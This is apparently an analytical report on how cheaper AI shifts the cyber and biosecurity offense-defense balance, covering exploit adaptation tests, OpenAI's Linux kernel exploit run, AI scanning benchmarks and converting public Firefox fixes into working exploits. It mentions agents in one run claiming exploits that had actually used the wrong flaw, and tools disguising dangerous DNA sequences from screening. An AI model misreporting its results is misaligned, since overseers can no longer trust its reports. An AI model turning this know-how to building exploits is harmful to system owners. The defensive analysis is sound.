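Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts before the fix, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and eventually millions. Many of these attempts were not attacks. In about a third of the traffic that Fastly recorded from tools named after the flaw, the sender claimed a defensive purpose, such as an authorised check. Webglobe received thousands of suspicious requests and concluded that most came from scanners looking for vulnerable servers.

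The best-documented real attack hit 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and one management server in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The intruder had found about 19,000 devices and selected 240 as targets, according to the security company Kaspersky, whose findings @IT summarises. Inside one network affiliated with the US government, the intruder used a stolen password to look up every user account, then tried to guess the accounts' passwords (Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*).

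That intrusion also shows why it matters how hard an attack is to remedy. One version of the attack can read passwords and access keys out of a server's memory without leaving a malicious program behind. Patching the server doesn't stop the thief from using them, so the owner also has to change them and end every open session, which is slow and can break other systems.

Some experts concluded that the industry had exaggerated the threat. The table's test gives that view some support, because tens of millions of servers were apparently unprotected and there was no known wave of break-ins in the first month. But a security specialist told Information Age that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later (*Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*). A capability can also look harmless because most attackers do not have it yet.

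### Adapting the exploit to a new target

PHP2Shell is hard to use because an exploit has to match the exact build of PHP, the memory settings and the way the site distributes requests. An exploit for one server rarely works on another. Hacktron's *php2shell* tested which AI models can make the necessary changes. It gave five models a working exploit for one set-up and asked them to adapt it to a different one, a copy of the software behind Wikipedia running on an isolated server. The models could reach the server only through web requests and had to retrieve a hidden file.

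| Model | Weights | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded | 3 hours 28 minutes | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded | 6 hours 10 minutes | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | Worked only on a local copy | Over 20 hours | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | Failed | Over 20 hours | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Failed | Over 18 hours | $120 |

Price does not explain which models succeeded, since Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about as much to run as the two closed models but did not complete even the first stage. Hacktron suggests that few attacks succeeded partly because developers vet and monitor users of the strongest closed models, so most criminals have to use open ones. It also thinks many criminals have easier ways to make money.

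The test used one target and produced one result per model, so luck could have affected the ranking. It also cannot show that attackers need a frontier model. Whoever breached the firewalls adapted an exploit, and Dream found signs of AI-assisted tools but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The attacker also reduced the work by choosing firewalls that ran the same software version, so one adaptation could work on many of them.

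If Hacktron is right, the capability lag partly protects the servers that are still vulnerable, but only temporarily. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. If the four-to-seven-month lag measured in hacking holds, an open model would be able to do the same work between November 2026 and February 2027. It could be later, because open models have tended to take longer to catch up on long attacks. But many servers will probably still be running the old versions of PHP then, even though their owners will have had months of warning.

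### One flaw after another

Adapting to AI that finds flaws takes more than installing one patch. On 19 November, PHP released fixes for further critical vulnerabilities. The release fixed 18 numbered flaws in the newest version alone (Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*). Most of the critical ones can be exploited only with unusual settings, but everyone running PHP had to update again.

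The average number of unpatched serious flaws on a server is the rate at which new ones become public multiplied by the time its owner takes to fix them. If one appears every month and the owner takes three months to fix it, the server has three unpatched flaws on average. If the owner takes a week, the average is about 0.23, so the server is fully patched most of the time. As AI speeds up discovery, owners have to patch proportionally faster to stay as safe as they were.

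This time varied widely in other October incidents. When a researcher reported eight compromised keys that could have let attackers impersonate websites, Google's Chrome browser blocked the keys within two hours, because Google can update its users' browsers itself. Plex, which makes software for home media servers, had released a fix for flaws in its software in early August. Many owners had not installed it by mid-October, so attackers still found vulnerable machines a day after a researcher publicly described the flaws.

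### Machines that last longer than the lag

Industrial and medical equipment is much harder to update than a website. Owners may have to stop production or take a device away from patients, and many machines stay in use for ten or twenty years. Forescout says these devices are often unmanaged and unpatched. SC Media's *Botnets driving attacks on PHP servers, IoT devices, cloud gateways* cites figures from Phosphorus that 68% of connected devices run software with critical vulnerabilities and 26% no longer receive updates from their makers. Phosphorus sells protection for such devices, and its figures also cover cameras and printers, so they are only a rough guide to hospitals and factories.

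When a machine no longer gets updates, the only complete repair is to replace it. If a type of machine lasts 15 years and owners replace units at a steady rate, they replace about 2% of them in four months. A restriction that lasts a few months therefore does almost nothing to protect these machines unless owners use the time to isolate them. Owners can disconnect machines from the internet, or put them behind a system that blocks outside connections, in days or weeks. This leaves the flaw in place but prevents most attackers from reaching it. Palo Alto Networks similarly told customers to stop exposing its firewalls' management pages to the internet.

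### Screening, vaccines and masks

Biological defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA (a form of avoidance), can also take years to build. The US government first published screening guidance for suppliers in 2010, and 15 years later most countries had still not made screening compulsory. The delay comes from having to get every supplier to take part.

Improving existing screening is quicker. In 2023, Microsoft researchers discovered that AI protein-design tools could disguise dangerous sequences so that screening software missed them. They worked with the software's makers to develop and distribute an upgrade in about ten months. The upgraded software still missed about 3% of the sequences most likely to work. Open models trail the leading models in general ability by four to eight months, which is less time than the upgrade took, though nobody has established that the same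 lag applies to biological design tools.

A vaccine against a new pathogen takes at least as long. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. That was exceptionally fast, yet by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Vaccine developers can use the time gained by restricting AI to prepare factories, trial procedures and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, but they cannot get a head start on a particular vaccine because they do not know which pathogen an attacker will choose.

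Protective equipment works against many airborne pathogens, including unknown ones, and manufacturers already know how to make it. How fast it helps depends almost entirely on whether someone bought it in advance. The US gave out most of the respirator masks in its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not adequately replaced them when Covid-19 arrived, so hospitals ran short within weeks.

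The table compares these times with a capability lag of four to eight months.

| Adaptation | Time it takes | Finished within the lag? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a bad key in a browser | Hours | Yes |
| Patching supported software | Hours to months | Usually, if the owner has staff to do it |
| Replacing unsupported software | Months to years | Often not |
| Disconnecting vulnerable equipment | Days to weeks | Yes, where it can work offline |
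| Replacing industrial and medical equipment | Years | No |
| Upgrading existing DNA screening | About ten months in one case | Probably not |
| Getting all DNA suppliers to screen | More than 15 years so far | No |
| Developing and distributing a new vaccine | About a year, then longer for poor countries | No |
| Supplying protective equipment | Days from a stockpile, months without one | Only with a stockpile |

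Society most clearly fails to adapt in time when a defence requires replacing physical equipment or getting every supplier to cooperate. Work on such defences starts too late if it waits until a frontier model first shows a dangerous capability. Protecting old hospital equipment by 2027, for example, would have required decisions several years earlier, when nobody could say exactly which attacks AI would make cheap.

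## Whether defenders gain as fast as attackers

Cheap AI can search the software that hospitals use and find flaws before an attacker does, though it cannot replace a hospital's old equipment. If defenders gain as much from the falling price as attackers do, wider access need not lead to more harm.

### A balance that can change direction

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, define it by what each side has to spend. Let *F*(*A*, *D*) be the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. For a chosen level of success *S*, one measure of the balance is

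*R* = *D* / *A*′,

where *A*′ is the smallest investment for which *F*(*A*′, *D*) = *S*. A larger *R* means an easier attack. If a company spends $1 million on security and an attacker needs $250,000 for an even chance of breaking in, *R* is 4. If the company doubles its spending and the attacker then needs $1 million, *R* falls to 2. The balance can therefore change as spending grows, even if both sides use the same technology as before.

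Garfinkel and Dafoe use a border wall to illustrate how defence can improve faster than spending on it. A wall along half the border does little good, because an invader can go around it. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall much more than twice as effective. Their models suggest a similar pattern for undiscovered software flaws. As both sides invest more, attackers gain at first because they find flaws that defenders have missed. Once defenders can find nearly every flaw, attackers have few left to use. A fall in the price of AI works like a rise in investment, since the same budget pays for more searching.

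In a simple example, a program has 100 flaws, and each scan has a 15% chance of finding any given flaw. Attackers and defenders run the same number of scans, and defenders immediately fix whatever they find.

| Scans by each side | Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker finds | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 48 | 25 | Over 99.9% |
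| 14 | 90 | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 99 | 0.8 | 53% |
| 45 | 99.9 | 0.07 | 6% |

If prices fall enough for both sides to run four scans instead of one, the number of flaws open to the attacker almost doubles. If prices fall further and both sides run 30 scans, nearly all of those flaws are removed. But an attacker who needs only one flaw is almost certain to have one even when defenders find 90% of them.

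The pattern is not universal. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it may hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people also use the term "offense-defense balance" for the damage attacks do, or for how tempting it is to attack. It questions the value of asking which side the balance favours, because the goal is to help defenders either way. That is reasonable advice for choosing a policy, but predicting whether harm will rise as AI gets cheaper requires knowing which way the balance is moving.

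### A search of the Linux kernel

Defenders have several advantages that could take them past the turning point. They often get the best models first, and AISI estimates that open models take four to seven months to catch up in hacking. A company can search its own source code, which outsiders may not have, and it knows how its systems are set up. It can also pay for the work from an ordinary budget. Once someone has written a fix, it protects everyone who installs it.

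OpenAI tried this on a large scale in mid-October 2026, using an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system behind Android phones and most cloud computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the steps:

- AI agents selected the 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security.
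- Other agents searched that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
- A third group reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated machines, which took 30 hours.
- The last group wrote exploits that turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. After removing duplicates, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws with a working exploit.

The run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's prices, or $1,279 per exploit, and the system also wrote a patch for each flaw. If a million organisations use the affected code, the cost per flaw is about a tenth of a cent per organisation. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. That is about $3,100 each, so the price per exploit fell by more than half in three months if the two runs are comparable.

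OpenAI put the value of the 948 exploits at $18.9 million to $66.3 million, based on the $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests have paid for a single exploit. No contest would pay that price 948 times, so the total means little. In a smaller but more convincing test, the system produced 21 exploits for $32,936 on a hardened version of the kernel that Google uses for its own reward programme. OpenAI estimates that Google would pay about $1.5 million in rewards for them. Defensive searching can evidently pay for itself while rewards stay this high.

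TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says OpenAI's report reads like marketing for its next model. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but 20 had used a different flaw from the one they were supposed to test. People therefore reviewed each exploit and patch before OpenAI sent anything to the kernel's maintainers. The exploits are only part of an attack, because an intruder first needs some access to the machine.

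By the end of the ten-day project, 61 of the flaws had a fix in the main kernel code, 43 had one in preparation, and people were discussing another 299 in public. Hackaday credits this work to other contributors. If those contributors found all of these flaws independently, they had already found about 43% of what OpenAI's model found, and attackers could probably have done the same. If open models continue to trail by the lag AISI reports, one could do comparable work between February and May 2027.

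### Cheap scans and thorough ones

The security company Semgrep tested how well cheaper models find a common flaw in which a website fails to check whether a user may see the record they ask for. *We have Mythos at Home* (Semgrep, 2026) reports that in June the open-weight GLM-5.2 found such flaws in real open-source software for about $0.17 each and did better than Anthropic's coding agent. Semgrep cautioned that this was one task, one dataset and one run. It also sells the scanning system that came first in the test.

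A repeat in August gave less favorable results for the open models. The table shows selected results from Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026).

| Model | Share of all flaws found | Share of reports that were correct | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 74% | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35% | 79% | $0.08 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16% | 83% | $0.23 |
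| GLM-5.3 | 14% | 82% | $0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7% | 89% | $0.02 |

An attacker can stop at the first useful flaw, so the cost per flaw is the right figure for attackers. DeepSeek V4 Flash finds flaws for two cents each. A defender who wants to leave no flaws needs to find a high share of them, and even the best model in the test missed two in five.

Running a cheap model many times might make up for this. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* reports that most models find about 15% of the flaws per scan and that repeat scans find different ones. If the scans were independent, 14 would find 90% of the flaws and 30 would find 99%. But some flaws are probably so hard to recognise that a weak model misses them every time. Both defenders and attackers would need a better model to find those.

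### One exploit against many repairs

An attacker needs only one working exploit, but a defender has to repair each flaw without breaking anything else. Current models seem to be worse at patching flaws than at exploiting them. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on smart contracts, using 541 real incidents. The best scores were 43.7% for exploiting a flaw and 23.4% for patching one. The gap is only a rough indication, because the two scores measure different tasks. OpenAI's kernel run suggests that newer models write patches more reliably, though a person still had to check them.

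Mistakes also tend to hurt defenders more than attackers. A failed exploit usually wastes a few dollars of inference, though it may alert the target. A faulty patch can stop a factory or take a hospital's records offline, so careful owners test patches before installing them, while attackers can skip testing.

Many targets have nobody to do the defensive work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at organisations that lag behind the best defenders. Large technology companies are willing to pay for advanced defences, and their customers get some of the benefit when they use an iPhone or host a service with Google. But those customers often run software they wrote or adapted in-house, which they must secure themselves. Cheap scanning helps them only if someone on staff can run the scan and act on the results.

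### Thieves and bounty hunters

Even when attackers and defenders use the same tool at the same price, one side may earn more from it. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that lets a language model read a contract's code, write an exploit and test it on a copy of the blockchain. Across six models, A1 reproduced exploits for 26 of 36 contracts that real attackers had robbed, at a cost of $0.01 to $3.59 per attempt.

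They then estimated when continuous searching is profitable, assuming that one contract in 1,000 has a flaw of this kind. An attacker breaks even if the flaw puts $6,000 at risk, but a defender breaks even only if it puts $60,000 at risk. With the most expensive model, 1,000 attempts cost $3,590, and it succeeds on about 54% of vulnerable contracts, so each find costs about $6,600, close to the attacker's break-even figure. The defender earns a bounty for reporting the flaw, which would explain the tenfold gap if the bounty were a tenth of the money at risk.

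A lower price doesn't close this gap. If searching became ten times cheaper, the thresholds would fall to $600 and $6,000, and contracts worth between those two sums would still attract thieves but not bounty hunters. The contract's owner, however, stands to lose the full amount, so if a thief would otherwise have found the flaw, an owner who scans the contract breaks even at about the same value as the thief. The asymmetry comes from how defenders are paid, and larger bounties or routine scanning by owners would reduce it.

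Owners can also scan a contract before they publish it, when thieves can't yet attack it. In Gervais and Zhou's simulation of past attacks, the chance of success fell from 86–89% when a flaw was detected immediately to 6–21% after a week's delay.

The dollar thresholds depend on how often the models succeed. If attackers fail more often than A1 did, their break-even point rises in proportion. Other tests have produced conflicting results on success rates. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) gave five AI agents six hours for each of 22 real incidents, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. In CyberChainBench, published three months later, the top agent took $57.4 million in simulated funds from 200 cases at $2.39 per case. The tests used different incidents and set-ups, so comparing them doesn't show how much the models improved in those three months.

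### From a published fix to a working exploit

When defenders repair a flaw in public, they also show attackers where it was. Epoch AI tested how useful this is to someone with a cheap model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the experiments, which used GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, puts many fixes into its public code before shipping them to users, so anyone can read those fixes before users can install them.

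The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, with only the information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six, in as little as 12 hours, and each success cost about $1,000 in computing. In every case, it built a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who loaded the page and send the file to the attacker.

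The $1,000 does not include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, or at least about $17,000 for each of the six versions. They wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but few such hackers could pay for the preparation. An organised group could, and others could avoid most of the expense if somebody shared the finished set-up.

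The six successes are also less independent than they look. Against the most recent versions, the model always had to combine the flaw revealed by the fix with the same second, non-public flaw. The researchers reported that second flaw and Mozilla patched it on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder unless a model finds a replacement.

The team also spent around $100,000 trying the same approach on Google's Chrome, but it failed. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a more capable open model might succeed. The failure does show that the Firefox result does not automatically carry over to other well-defended software.

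No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, interfered. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

### What a shorter patch gap would change

When defenders repair more flaws with AI, they also publish more information that attackers can use against systems that haven't installed the fixes. According to Google figures cited by ENTER.CO, the number of flaws disclosed per month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. If the time between a fix's release and its installation stayed the same, attackers would have had about twice as many published but uninstalled fixes to choose from in August as in January.

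Keeping source code private offers less protection than it used to. Models are getting better at turning a compiled program back into readable code, which lets an attacker compare the code from before and after an update. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows. Epoch AI has not tested open models on this task.

Attackers can use an exploit built from a fix for the length of the patch gap minus the time it takes to build the exploit. With a seven-day gap and a build time of 12 to 48 hours, they have 5 to 6.5 days. A one-day gap would leave them at most half a day, and a 12-hour gap would leave them no time. But if better models cut the build time to an hour, even a 12-hour gap would give attackers 11 hours.

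Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may not be fast enough. They recommend moving fixes from test versions to the public release more quickly and keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. They also advise against publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. But faster releases leave less time for testing, and volunteers who develop software in public can't easily hide their work.

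Shorter gaps help most where the maker can update users' machines directly, as with browsers. After PHP2Shell, fixes for supported versions were available immediately, but millions of owners still had to install them.

### Cheaper discovery and slow deployment

Falling AI prices make it cheaper for both attackers and defenders to find software vulnerabilities. Defenders also have to deploy fixes, which means testing patches, restarting machines and reaching owners who may not be paying attention. Cheaper inference does little to reduce the cost of that work.

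The earlier example assumed that defenders fix every flaw they find. The table drops that assumption and shows how many of the 100 flaws the attacker can use.

| Share of known flaws fixed in time | 1 scan each | 4 scans each | 30 scans each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 25 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 13 | 27 | 11 |
| 50% | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| 12% | 15 | 45 | 87 |

If each side finds a share *x* of the flaws and defenders fix a share *f* of those they find, the attacker can use a share *x*(1 − *fx*). This share is largest at *x* = 1/(2*f*), and beyond that point more searching by both sides helps defenders. When *f* is 50% or less, that point is at or beyond *x* = 100%, so more searching always gives attackers more flaws to use. The 12% in the last row is the share of reported open-source flaws that maintainers had patched seven months into Project Glasswing. That share may rise with time, but it is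 far below the 50% it would have to exceed before better discovery could favour defenders.

A Linux flaw from October shows that a fix can be slow to reach users. The flaw, reported by a researcher at Anthropic, could let an outsider take over some servers without logging in. Hackaday reports that the kernel's maintainers published a four-line fix in the middle of the month. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used versions of Linux, had still not finished passing it on to their users. By then, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and had seen scans that seemed to be looking for the flaw. Hackaday knew of no mass attacks. Owners could also protect their servers by switching off the affected feature, which is much quicker than waiting for a patch.

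*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using a theoretical model in which a defender divides money between finding flaws and responding faster. When attacks are very cheap, the defender should put all the extra money into response. This cuts the expected time under an attacker's control from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, compared with a defender who can invest only in discovery. When attacks cost twice as much, the defender should invest in both. The numbers depend on the values its authors chose, but the model gives a reason to doubt that defenders should match every improvement in attackers' tools with more scanning.

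AI can speed up parts of deployment. OpenAI's agents wrote patches as well as exploits, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme that pairs models with security engineers who review findings and help maintainers fix them. OpenAI acknowledges in the announcement that discovery alone does not protect users. A model might also test patches on copies of a customer's system, which would remove one reason for delay. But it cannot decide when a factory may stop its machines, or install an update on a device whose maker no longer exists.

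### Fraud and biology

Defenders against fraud can deploy new protections quickly, but they can't eliminate people's vulnerability to it. An email provider or bank can update a filter for all its customers within hours, and cheap models make it affordable to examine every message rather than a sample. But a person who has learned to recognise one trick can still fall for another, and the number of possible stories is practically unlimited. Defenders therefore can't prepare people for nearly all of them, the way they might find and repair nearly all the flaws in a program.

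Fraudsters can also use AI to learn what gets past a filter. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) includes this effect in a mathematical model of an AI arms race in security. In the model, the attacker's AI makes the defender's AI less effective, and the loss grows with the amount the defender has invested. More spending on both sides therefore doesn't necessarily shift the advantage to defenders. Fraudsters can also send thousands of messages that fail, while a filter has to avoid mistakes, because wrongly blocking 0.1% of a billion honest messages stops a million. Banks can partly avoid this contest by delaying large payments to new recipients, which works no matter how convincing the message was.

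Biology looks worse for defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Better models may not restore the balance. Pilz and colleagues explain that even a very capable protein-design model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. They add that the defender's better model has less of an advantage as performance in a field approaches its ceiling.

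Biological defences are also slower and more expensive to deploy than software defences, since nobody can send a vaccine to a billion people overnight. However, attackers have physical work to do too, and cheap inference does not remove it. A falling price therefore changes the balance between attackers and defenders less directly in biology than in hacking. Defences that do not depend on the pathogen's design offer the best chance of closing every vulnerability at once. For example, a filter that removes particles from indoor air works the same way whichever virus they carry.
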